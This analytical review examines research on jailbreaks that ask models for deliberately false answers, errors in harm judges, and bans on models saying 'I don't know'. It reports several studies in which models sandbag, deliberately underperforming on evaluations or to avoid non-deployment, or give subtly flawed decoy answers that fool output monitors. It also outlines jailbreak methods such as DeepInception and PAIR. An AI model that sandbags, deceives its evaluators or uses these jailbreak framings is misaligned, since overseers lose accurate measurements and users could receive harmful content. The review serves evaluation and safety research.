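The alternative is to have the model consider what each request would do. Meguimtsop and Acuna tried a system prompt that told models to state whether a request would facilitate misconduct before responding. Refusal of misconduct requests rose from 58% to 87%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 2% to 6%. A list of principles of responsible research, with an instruction not to assist with violations, did about as well, at 86% and 4%. The harmless requests all came from research, so these figures do not show how often models would refuse novelists or teachers who need wrong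 answers. The benefit also varied by model. On the most covert requests, assessing first raised refusal from 8.5% to 86% for DeepSeek V3.2, but only from 5.6% to 31.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

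## Whether answers requested as false are in fact false

A jailbreak helps a criminal only if the answer it produces works. The jailbreak by Zhou and colleagues asks for false answers, so it would mostly produce useless instructions if models reliably wrote false ones. Zhou and colleagues argue that it is more dangerous than that, because language models are "involuntary truth-tellers" that, when asked for a wrong solution, give the right one and call it wrong.

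### The pilot experiment

They start from the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth. A model answering 1/2 + 1/3 honestly only has to work out 5/6, but to give a convincing false answer it has to recognise that 5/6 is right, avoid writing it and find something else that looks right, such as 2/5, which a pupil gets by adding the tops and bottoms separately. Earlier research had found that models were poor at judging their own answers, so it was unclear whether they could do this.

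Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition maths), HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and ProofWriter (chains of logical deduction). The model answered each question in an honest mode, where the prompt told it to think step by step, and in a deliberately wrong mode, where the prompt asked for a fallacious step-by-step solution and an explanation of the mistake. The researchers compared the final answers with the correct ones.

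GPT-3.5 Turbo was nearly as accurate when asked for wrong answers as it was in the honest mode on all four benchmarks. If it could give wrong answers on request, its accuracy should have fallen sharply.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a fallacious solution to 1/2 + 1/3. It rewrote the sum as 3/6 + 2/6 and got 5/6, which is correct. When it then had to say which step was mistaken, it picked the addition and explained that the sum should be "5/6, not 5/6". In an example from HotPotQA, the model correctly worked out that the author of *Fifty Shades Freed* is English, then rejected this as an unsupported assumption about her pen name.

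One possible reason is that models write one token at a time. After 3/6 + 2/6, the most likely continuation by far is 5/6. To write a false solution, the model has to choose a less likely continuation at some step and then build on the error. The pilot did not test this explanation.

The scoring would have counted a fallacious solution with a correct final answer as a failure to lie, even though such a solution does what the prompt asked. The prompt in the printed examples asks for a fallacious solution and does not say that the final answer must be wrong. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, although the method is nonsense.

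The reasoning in both printed examples is sound, so they are not cases of this kind, and Zhou and colleagues say they saw the same behaviour across the benchmarks. But they do not report how many of the correct final answers came from correct steps, which matters for the jailbreak because a dangerous procedure consists of steps. The pilot also used only one model, and three of its four benchmarks have little in common with practical instructions, so it is weak support for a general claim about language models.

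### Harm scores for false answers and for fiction

The main experiment offers indirect support. GPT-4 refused almost nothing under either the request for a false answer or the fiction-based DeepInception. But the attack success rate was 73.8% for false answers and 0% for DeepInception. Dividing success by bypass estimates how often a reply that was not a refusal got the top harm score:

$$\text{DeepInception: } \frac{0}{100} = 0\%, \qquad \text{false answer: } \frac{73.8}{96.3} \approx 76.6\%.$$

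The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | False answer: attack success | False answer: success ÷ bypass | DeepInception: attack success | DeepInception: success ÷ bypass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88.1% | 88.1% | 16% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 73.1% | 88.6% | 78% | 78% |
| Vicuna 7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.4% | 52.7% | 10.0% | 17.2% |

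These ratios are approximate, because the phrase list that detects refusals and the judge that scores harm can give conflicting results. GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request, has an attack success rate of 54% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but a bypass rate of 30%, which would make the ratio 180%. The difference is still large on Vicuna and Llama 3, where the researchers ran both attacks themselves instead of taking DeepInception's figures from earlier papers. DeepInception had the higher attack success rate only on Gemini-Pro.

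Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model asked for a false procedure cannot invent one and gives the true one instead, whereas a model asked for science fiction writes science fiction, which is of little use. In their two example replies about insider trading, the DeepInception reply is full of science-fiction terms, while the reply to the request for a false procedure gives factual, detailed steps.

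The suggestion about fiction is plausible, but the high scores for false answers have another possible explanation. The prompt asked for a convincing falsehood, and a judge that cannot tell a good fake from a working procedure would also give the fake a 5. Zhou and colleagues do not report checking whether the procedures would work, so the attack success rate of 73.8% is consistent with GPT-4 producing either working procedures or convincing false ones.

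The effect of asking for a convincing falsehood is just as ambiguous. Adding that demand to a bare request for a false answer raised the attack success rate from 30% to 65% on Gemini-Pro, but did not raise it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini-Pro may have revealed more true information or written more convincing falsehoods. The only direct evidence that the answers are true is therefore the pilot, which tested a different kind of question on one of the weaker models.

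### How often judges mistake a wrong answer for a harmful one

Judges do make this mistake. In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024), Mei, Liu and colleagues argue that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations. Some replies start to help but then drift off the subject, while others contradict themselves, give instructions that would not work, or argue against the harmful act.

The BabyBLUE benchmark further checks replies that an ordinary classifier has flagged as harmful. Depending on the request, it tests whether the text is coherent, whether it uses the details in the prompt, whether code runs in an isolated environment, and whether factual claims match reference answers from human experts.

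To test the method, Mei and colleagues had experts review 200 replies, and the experts judged 90 harmful and 110 not harmful. The table compares BabyBLUE with AdvBench's list of refusal phrases and with the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

| Method | Replies flagged as harmful | Flagged wrongly | Harmful replies missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench phrase list | 95 | 55 | 50 |
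| HarmBench classifier | 110 | 40 | 20 |
| BabyBLUE | 79 | 11 | 22 |

The experts judged that more than a third of the replies flagged by the HarmBench classifier were not harmful. An attack's measured success rate can vary greatly with the method used to judge replies. On a set of requests whose answers are especially hard to check, the prompt-rewriting attack PAIR had a success rate against Vicuna of 74% by the phrase list, 50% by the HarmBench classifier and 28% by BabyBLUE.

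These results don't justify cutting the figures for false answers by a third. Zhou and colleagues scored answers using GPT-4 and a detailed guide, not the HarmBench classifier, and none of the attacks in these comparisons involves a request for a false answer. BabyBLUE can also miss errors, because it relies partly on a language model's own knowledge where it has no expert reference. Mei and colleagues found that closed models were more likely than open ones to produce genuinely harmful content, so errors may have been less common in GPT-4's replies than in Vicuna's.

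### Accuracy lost under jailbreaks

Researchers can measure accuracy without a judge when questions have known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions, applied jailbreaks and marked the answers. They created the refusals by telling the model in its system prompt to refuse a topic such as maths, by fine-tuning it to refuse the topic, or by rewording school maths problems to sound dangerous. In a simple example of rewording, 1 + 1 becomes a sum about bombs. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems because of its existing safety training.

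The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{original}}}.$$

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions a model answers, so refusals do not count as errors. Suppose a maths tutor would normally get 90 of 100 questions right, but its developer has told it to refuse them all. A jailbreak gets it to answer 80, and 60 of those answers are right. Its jailbroken accuracy is 60/80 = 75%, so the tax is (90 − 75)/90, or about 17%.

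Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks and found that they reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. When a system prompt instructed it to refuse maths and PAIR was used to make it answer, it lost up to 91% of that accuracy, which would leave about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including one that countermanded the system prompt and many-shot jailbreaking, which filled the prompt with examples of answered questions. The loss showed no clear relation to how often an attack succeeded, and it was not lower for larger models. On the dangerous-sounding maths problems, PAIR and the similar attack TAP got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by up to 26%.

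Getting past refusal does not in itself make a model less accurate, but nearly all of its answers can be wrong even when the bypass rate is high. DeepInception's results on GPT-4 look similar, although its low harm scores do not measure accuracy.

None of the eight attacks involves asking for a false answer, but the same method could test the truth-teller claim quite directly. Researchers could train a model to refuse maths, ask it for convincing wrong solutions and mark both the final answers and the steps. The tax would be close to zero if the model could not avoid giving correct solutions, and would approach 100% if it could write convincing wrong ones. Researchers cannot use GPT-4's harm scores to distinguish between these outcomes.

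### Answers that models make wrong on purpose

Errors in jailbroken answers may be accidental, but some models also give wrong answers deliberately. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly incorrect or otherwise harmless in practice. They call this strategic dishonesty. A model can prefer this strategy even when it could refuse.

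These models give a wrong answer and present it as right, nearly the reverse of the pilot, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a right answer and labelled it wrong. More capable models were better at presenting wrong answers as right. Willingness to do so varied unpredictably, even within one model family, and Panfilov and colleagues found no apparent cause.

The dishonest answers fooled every tested monitor that looks for jailbreaks by reading the model's output. An evaluation could therefore record a successful jailbreak when the attacker had received a decoy. This problem is more serious for the truth-teller claim than ordinary judging errors are, because a model that writes good decoys produces the kind of answer that gets a high harm score.

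Papernotes' summary of *Strategic Dishonesty* describes two tests. In one, a prompt told more than 80 models that they could not be honest, helpful and harmless at the same time, and asked them to choose which to give up. Grok-3 rarely gave up honesty, while Grok-4 often did. In the other, the researchers told models to answer harmful requests with text that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. According to Papernotes, the judges counted more of these decoys as successful jailbreaks when they came from more capable models. StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, was among the judges that misclassified the decoys.

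The decoy instruction, which asked for a flawed answer to a harmful request, is close to the jailbreak instruction that Zhou and colleagues used. The important difference is that the decoy instruction made clear that the answer should be safe, so a model had a reason to leave out anything useful. The jailbreak asked for a false answer without asking for a safe one. A model might therefore write harmless answers under the decoy instruction and still leak useful information under the jailbreak.

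Panfilov and colleagues also found that probes on the models' activations could reliably tell dishonest answers from failed attempts to help. They checked the probes on data with verifiable outcomes, which, according to Papernotes, included the dangerous-sounding maths problems from the work on the jailbreak tax. If a model solves a problem about unicorns but gets the same problem wrong when it is reworded to be about bombs, it probably doesn't lack the ability to solve it.

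Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that a probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when they set it to raise false alarms on 1% of unrelated chats. Their tests included deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. They still considered the probe too weak to serve as a robust defence. A probe could help show whether a model represents an answer requested as false as deceptive, but someone would still have to check whether the answer was true.

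### Whether newer models can give wrong answers on request

The best recent evidence comes from research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which the system prompt told a model to answer incorrectly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions that it readily answered correctly under other instructions. In another experiment, a model performed worse after learning that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

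Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, measured this on four-option questions. They told models to perform at a given percentage of their normal ability and recorded their actual accuracy:

| Requested level | Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No request | 90.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% of normal | about 90% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
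| 60% of normal | about 90% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% of normal | 89.6% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| Lowest request reported | 89.6% (at 40%) | 1.2% (at 20%) | 1.2% (at 30%) |

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were bad at hitting the requested level but very good at being wrong. A model that guesses gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. More precisely, if the correct letter is $c$ in a share $p_c$ of the questions and the model picks $c$ in a share $q_c$ of its answers without regard to which one is correct, its expected accuracy is

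$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \sum_c p_c q_c \;\geq\; \min_c p_c.$$

If a model picked letters without using the correct answer, its expected accuracy could not be lower than the share of the rarest letter in the answer key. An accuracy of 1.2% is far below that share, so the models must have recognised the correct answers and avoided them. Zhou and colleagues thought a successful lie requires three abilities, including these two.

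The small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-4B, kept answering correctly, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in the pilot. But the instruction asked for a level of performance, not for false answers, so the model may not have followed it. Gan and colleagues also cite experiments by Cacioli in which small models told to underperform favoured one answer position instead of avoiding the correct option. Model size may therefore matter, and the truth-teller claim could still be true of some small models.

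The third ability is to make the wrong answer look real, as when a false procedure or proof has to stay plausible from one step to the next. Multiple-choice questions do not test this ability, because picking B when the answer is C requires no invention.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) comes closer because it includes written reasoning. The study had ten frontier models write answers with reasoning that was sometimes intentionally flawed, then asked each model to judge its own work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.79 in the test with wrong answers and wrong reasons, and 0.58 in the test with right answers and wrong reasons. These scores measure whether a model's judgments are consistent with its own work, not whether its answers are false. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly added 1/2 and 1/3 and then labeled its own solution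 wrong, so it could have passed such a test.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, produced large numbers of open-ended wrong answers to study how training on them affects models. They asked for incorrect answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, then had the model rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated the results from 1 to 10. In maths, a rating of 1 or 2 meant a mostly correct solution, 3 or 4 a single wrong step, and 9 or 10 nonsense. Enough answers fell across the range to fill five groups of increasing wrongness.

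A recent model can evidently write wrong solutions in full sentences when asked, and repeated requests can make its answers less accurate. Some of the answers it was asked to get wrong were still mostly correct. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues pooled the original answers with the rewrites, so the groups do not show how often a single request was enough to produce a wrong answer.

Together with the sandbagging results, this makes the 2024 claim too broad for current models, some of which can identify a right answer and withhold it, or write a long wrong one. These results don't show that models would do so when asked for a false answer to a dangerous question. Apparently no one has published a rerun of the pilot on newer models, and a model that can give a false answer may still copy a familiar procedure and change a detail because that is easier.

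Changing a detail may not make a harmful answer safe. Suppose a model is asked for a wrong value of 17 × 24 and writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68 and that the total is 398. The total is false, but both multiplications are right, and anyone who checks the addition gets 408. Similarly, a procedure with one false step could fail for a novice and still give an expert most of what they need. A grader who checked only the final result would count the procedure as a successful lie, and a harm judge might give it a 5. To find out how dangerous it is, someone would have to check each step and consider who could repair the mistake.

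## What happens when a model is forbidden to say it does not know

A model that knows the answer can honestly obey a ban on saying "I don't know", whereas a request for a false answer tells it to invent something. Customer-service bots, systems that answer questions from a company's documents, and programs that test models often impose such a ban through a system prompt that tells the model always to answer.

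Kumar ran two experiments on these bans in 2026. All the questions were harmless, such as ones about a passage that lacks the answer or about the capitals of countries that do not exist. The experiments therefore measured abstention and can't show whether a ban weakens refusal.

### Separating the threat from the instruction

Kumar designed the first experiment, *The Compliance Trap* (May 2026), to test whether models would scheme (deceive people strategically) when a prompt threatened their survival. Fewer than 2.5% of responses involved scheming, while wrong answers were much more common.

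The experiment used 11 models and 291 tasks, which tested whether a model could recognise an unanswerable question, ask for clarification of an ambiguous one, and spot mistakes in a proposed solution. Each model attempted every task three times per condition, and Kumar scored 67,221 answers in all. Five conditions separate the effect of a threat from that of an instruction to answer everything:

| Condition | Threat | Instruction to answer | Other text |
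| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | No | No | None |
| Length control | No | No | About 200 tokens of neutral advice to think step by step |
| Threat with reasoning | Yes | No | A request to show the work before answering |
| Threat with instruction | Yes | Yes | None |
| Harmless setting with instruction | No | Yes | A message about a quality audit |

The instruction told the model to answer every question directly with a letter, and not to refuse or claim that it lacked information.

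Eight of the 11 models lost between 11.9 and 30.2 percentage points of accuracy when given both the threat and the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the very small Gemma 2 2B barely changed. The same eight models also lost accuracy when the instruction came with the quality audit and no threat. The table gives both changes for six of these eight and for the two Claude models.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Change with threat and instruction | Change with instruction in a harmless setting |
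| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.3% | −30.2 | −9.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.1% | −20.8 | −17.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.4% | −19.2 | −12.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | −16.2 | −26.9 |
| Qwen3-80B | 78.6% | −13.6 | −12.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | −11.9 | −15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | −1.3 | −2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.3% | +0.2 | −2.9 |

These falls are too large to be chance, although the sample is smaller than it looks. Three attempts at the same task tend to give the same result. If the correlation between attempts is $\rho$, then $n$ answers, with $m$ attempts per task, carry about as much information as

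$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kumar reports correlations from 0.55 to 0.96, depending on the model, so the 873 answers per model and condition are worth between about 300 and 416. Even at 300, the smallest of the eight falls is more than three standard errors.

The instruction is evidently enough to cause a fall without any threat. Kumar also concludes that a threat without the instruction does nothing, but the evidence for this is weaker. The condition that tested it also asked the model to show its work, which might have offset any damage from the threat. The length control used for comparison also recommended step-by-step thinking, which partly accounts for this problem. A threat can matter when combined with the instruction, since DeepSeek V4 Pro lost three times as much with both as with the instruction alone. Gemini and GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern.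 Kumar suggests that a threat may make some models more cautious and so weaken the instruction's effect, but is unsure of this explanation.

Under the threat and the instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly stopped declining unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 100% at baseline to 15.7%. It could still work out answers that existed, as its accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.3 points. Kumar read all 445 of its failures in that condition and found only wrong answers, with no refusals or blank replies.

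### Obeying the instruction or believing the answer

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Ostrenia, an invented country, and may reply only with A for Selmport or B for Karvik. If it replies "B", it has followed the instructions, but it doesn't necessarily believe that Ostrenia has a capital, just as a pupil who guesses on an exam doesn't necessarily believe every guess.

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models simple sums with two wrong options, such as 0 + 0 with the choices 1 and 4, and told them to respond only with A or B. GPT-4o picked a wrong option every time, although it scored 100% when one option was right. The researchers then replaced the numerical options with random nouns. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one, which is unlikely to mean that they took a noun to be the answer to a sum. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math-7B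 always objected to the nouns.

In the standard version of this test, the demand for a letter was enough, even though nothing forbade the model to say that the options were wrong. Kumar's instruction combined a demand for a letter with a ban on claiming insufficient information, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the ban.

Góral and colleagues also found that models rejected invalid options much more often when asked to reason step by step. This makes the reasoning prompt in Kumar's threat condition a more serious complication, because such prompts can affect the behaviour Kumar was measuring.

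Asking a model for its confidence along with its answer is one way to distinguish obedience from belief. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* did this with transcripts that contained no information about the speaker's pain. The researchers told the model that a doctor needed a pain score immediately and that it could not abstain. They tried three wordings on 51 transcripts and counted an answer as a confident invention if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.7.

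| Model | Abstention: average (range over wordings) | Average confidence when it answered | Confident inventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% (92–100%) | 0.17 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% (90–100%) | 0.17 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% (29–100%) | 0.16 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% (14–92%) | 0.63 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% (18–100%) | 0.27 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% (29–45%) | 0.77 | 53% |
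| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% (0–45%) | 0.76 | 76% |

GPT-5.2 gave a number in 43% of cases but almost never with confidence, so it seems to have followed the instruction while signaling doubt. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B often claimed to be confident. In one case, the transcript read "10 inches" and a model reported a pain score of 10 with full confidence. The models reported their own confidence, so the figures may not match their internal states. Counting only abstentions would have treated GPT-5.2's hedged numbers and Llama's confident ones as the same failure.

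*PhantomFill* found a similar split within single replies. It gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, and a form with required fields. In all 20 cases, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented a customer quotation, and instead wrote in that free-text field that no quote was available.

Some evidence from inside models also suggests that a forced answer need not reflect a change in what the model represents about the problem. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used probes to compare models that abstained on an unsolvable maths problem with models that made something up. They differed mainly in how they represented what to say about solvability, rather than in how they represented whether the problem was solvable. The prompts did not forbid abstention, so nobody yet knows whether a ban has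 the same effect.

An answer that a model invents because it was told to can mislead the recipient as much as a wrong answer the model believes. A doctor who sees only a pain score, or a program that reads only an answer letter, has no sign that the model was guessing.

### Encouragement and prohibition

Kumar's follow-up is better evidence about the ban itself, because its questions called for names instead of letters. Kumar tested eight models in 5,470 evaluations, most of them about invented geography. The pressure in the system prompt varied across five levels, and Kumar measured the resistance rate, the share of replies that declined to invent an answer.

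| Level | System prompt | Resistance rate | Change from previous level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Describes a helpful assistant | 87.6% | |
| 2 | Encourages an answer even if the model is uncertain | 90.7% | +3.1 |
| 3 | Requires direct answers and forbids "I don't know" | 64.7% | −26.0 |
| 4 | Requires an answer without exception and forbids refusing | 53.7% | −11.0 |
| 5 | Threatens models that refuse with shutdown | 51.5% | −2.2 |

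The level 2 prompt allows the model to guess, and it did not raise fabrication. Resistance rose by 3.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 given about 637 replies per level, so the rise could well be chance, but a substantial fall is unlikely. Resistance dropped when the prompt forbade "I don't know", and adding a threat of shutdown had almost no further effect.

Competing objectives would explain this pattern. A model encouraged to guess can say that it has never heard of Ostrenia and still satisfy its training to be honest and follow instructions, but when it is forbidden to say it does not know, every honest reply breaks an instruction. If the pressure to be helpful were the cause, we would expect refusals to fall somewhat at level 2 already.

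Unlike the level 2 prompt, the level 3 prompt both demands a direct answer and forbids admitting ignorance, so the demand for directness alone might cause part of the drop in abstention. Kumar also used only one wording per level, and the drop between levels 2 and 3 might be less sharp with other wordings. In the test with pain scores, GPT-5.2's abstention rate ranged from 18% to 100% across three wordings of the same demand. Testing the demand for directness and the ban in separate prompts, each with several wordings, would settle both questions.

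Pressure to comply can make a model abstain more often if it is still free to say it does not know. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an insistent user asked models to confirm a claim that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Two of the models abstained more often than they did with no hint, gpt-oss by 41.3 points and Qwen3.5 by 21.1 points. Part of the rise may come from the request to confirm, since "I can't confirm that" counted as abstention.

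Kumar also tested whether a model is easier to pressure into inventing an answer after it has complied with earlier requests. Before the question about an invented place, the model answered three ordinary factual questions, all under the prompt from level 4. Resistance was 54.3%, compared with 53.7% without the earlier questions. Kumar takes this to mean that gradual commitment, which foot-in-the-door jailbreaks exploit, does not contribute to this kind of fabrication.

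That conclusion is too strong. If the replies are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about six. Kumar writes that the test would have detected a true effect of five points about 80% of the time, but with a standard error of 2.8 points it would have done so less than half the time. More importantly, the earlier questions had true answers, so answering them gave the model no practice at inventing. A closer analogue of gradual commitment would begin with a small invention, such as a street name in Ostrenia, and work up to the capital.

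Some additions made models more resistant even with the ban in place. Resistance rose to 72.2% when the three earlier questions were about real geography, and to 73.0% when the model was prompted to consider whether someone was pushing it to fabricate. Both rates were still below the 87.6% seen with the plain prompt.

### Small samples and disagreeing scorers

Kumar repeated the test with invented drugs, court cases and hardware. The drop between levels 2 and 3 was 21.5 points, close to the result for geography. Other findings from this part of the study are much less certain.

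At level 4, five different models had exactly the same resistance rate, 0.571. DeepSeek V3 had 0.786, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o had 1. The fractions 8/14 and 11/14 give the first two figures. If every model answered 14 questions, the overall rate would be

$$\frac{14 + 14 + 11 + 5 \times 8}{8 \times 14} = \frac{79}{112} \approx 70.5\%,$$

which is the rate Kumar reports. So each percentage probably comes from just 14 replies, and a score of 8 out of 14 has a standard error of 13 points. Kumar infers that safety training in medicine, law and technology gives vulnerable models about 22 points of extra resistance, and that a threat of shutdown can remove it. Samples of this size can suggest such ideas but can't establish them.

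The scoring adds further doubt. A program that searched for invented names and a language model acting as a judge both scored the replies. Kumar measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose both scorers classify 60% of replies as resistant. They would then agree by chance on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of replies. The kappa for geography was 0.402, which would mean agreement on about 71%. For drugs, law and hardware it was 0.078, which would mean about 56%, only slightly better than chance. Kumar relied on the judge for that part, explaining that the program missed some medical fabrications and wrongly flagged cautious medical language.

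An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the follow-up, and the same model was one of the eight tested and got a perfect score. Kumar fixed the conditions and scoring rules beforehand and points out that the main results hold when Claude is excluded. Kumar's other defence is that a simple program did the scoring, which is true for geography but not for the part that relied on the judge. An independent team could check the result fairly easily, since Kumar has published the data and code.

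### Why some models resist

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the resistance rates on invented geography:

| Model | Plain prompt | Level 4 prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84.4% | 51.1% |
| Mistral Large | 97.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 31.1% |
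| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 14.3% |

The last row is weak evidence because rate limits cut Qwen's run to 70 evaluations over eight conditions, and its 14.3% could reflect a single resistant reply out of seven. But Llama and Mistral also fell from near-perfect resistance to about a third, so a model's resistance under a plain prompt doesn't predict how it will behave when forbidden to say it does not know.

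Kumar argues that the Claude models resisted because of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using a written set of principles to guide a model's training. As evidence, Kumar notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same baseline accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the first experiment and still lost 16.2 points. A difference in general ability is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't show that Constitutional AI is the cause, because the two companies' models differ in many other ways. GPT-4o resisted almost as well as Claude, while GPT-4o mini, from the same company, did not.

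The Claude models do not resist everywhere either. In the first experiment, both lost accuracy on ambiguous questions that called for clarification, Sonnet by 20.2 points and Haiku by 14.1, although there were only 33 such tasks. In *PhantomFill*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had seen no replies to a social media post, but it described the public reaction in 90% of cases when a form required it and in 98% even in free text. Yet it never invented anything about the untranscribed support calls. DeepSeek-V3, which resisted only about half the time in Kumar's follow-up, abstained in 96% of the pain-score cases. Resistance seems to depend on the combination of model and task, so calling a model "immune" implies more stability than the results support.

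Testing the conjecture would require two versions of one model that differ only in training. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using training stages of the open model OLMo-2, as part of a study of over 30 models that had to answer from flawed or incomplete documents. They concluded that models can be trained to decline in such cases and that the alignment method affects whether they do, while larger size and longer reasoning didn't help. This is consistent with Kumar's view that training matters more than capability, but it isn't evidence about Constitutional AI in particular.

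### Checking system prompts

Kumar concludes that developers should search their system prompts for any sentence that forbids the model from declining, and remove or soften it. This is easier than defending against pressure in general. A company that wants fewer unhelpful replies could instead tell the model it may guess, which did not increase fabrication in the follow-up. Evaluators should check their prompts too, because a test that combines threats with an order to answer everything can't separate their effects.

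An output format can prevent a model from saying it does not know, and a search for forbidden phrases will miss this kind of ban. *PhantomFill* asked models how people reacted to posts whose replies were missing, first in free text, then with a form that included "insufficient evidence" as an option, and then with a form that required a substantive answer. The table shows how often the models invented an answer.

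| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Form without a way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 needed only the extra option. Haiku avoided inventing an answer on the last form by ignoring the format and writing an explanation. That is honest, but it would crash a program that needs a completed form. An explicit instruction not to infer people's feelings made no difference to four of six models when the form required an answer. Developers therefore have to check the form's fields as well as the prompt, especially fields with a fixed list of answers.

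Removing a ban on saying "I don't know" doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog without stating the dog's weight, which determines the dose. The models often answered even with no ban in place, and larger models were hardly better. Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. The judge in this test agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, and the models are now old, but the effect of reasoning training was consistent across datasets.

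A system prompt that described when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues consider this useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the models' underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

Newer work also finds that explicitly offering the option to abstain affects models more than the score they are told abstaining will earn. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models that a correct answer would score 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $t$. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ on average, so it should answer only when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention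 by less than one percentage point.

Kim and Jung (2026) found much the same in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, which used multiple-choice maths questions with the correct option removed. Changing the penalty for a wrong choice had little effect. On questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash had always solved when the correct option was present, telling it explicitly that there might be no valid option reduced its wrong choices from 31.2% to 9.1%. Even when told to abstain, GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 10.2% of such questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%.

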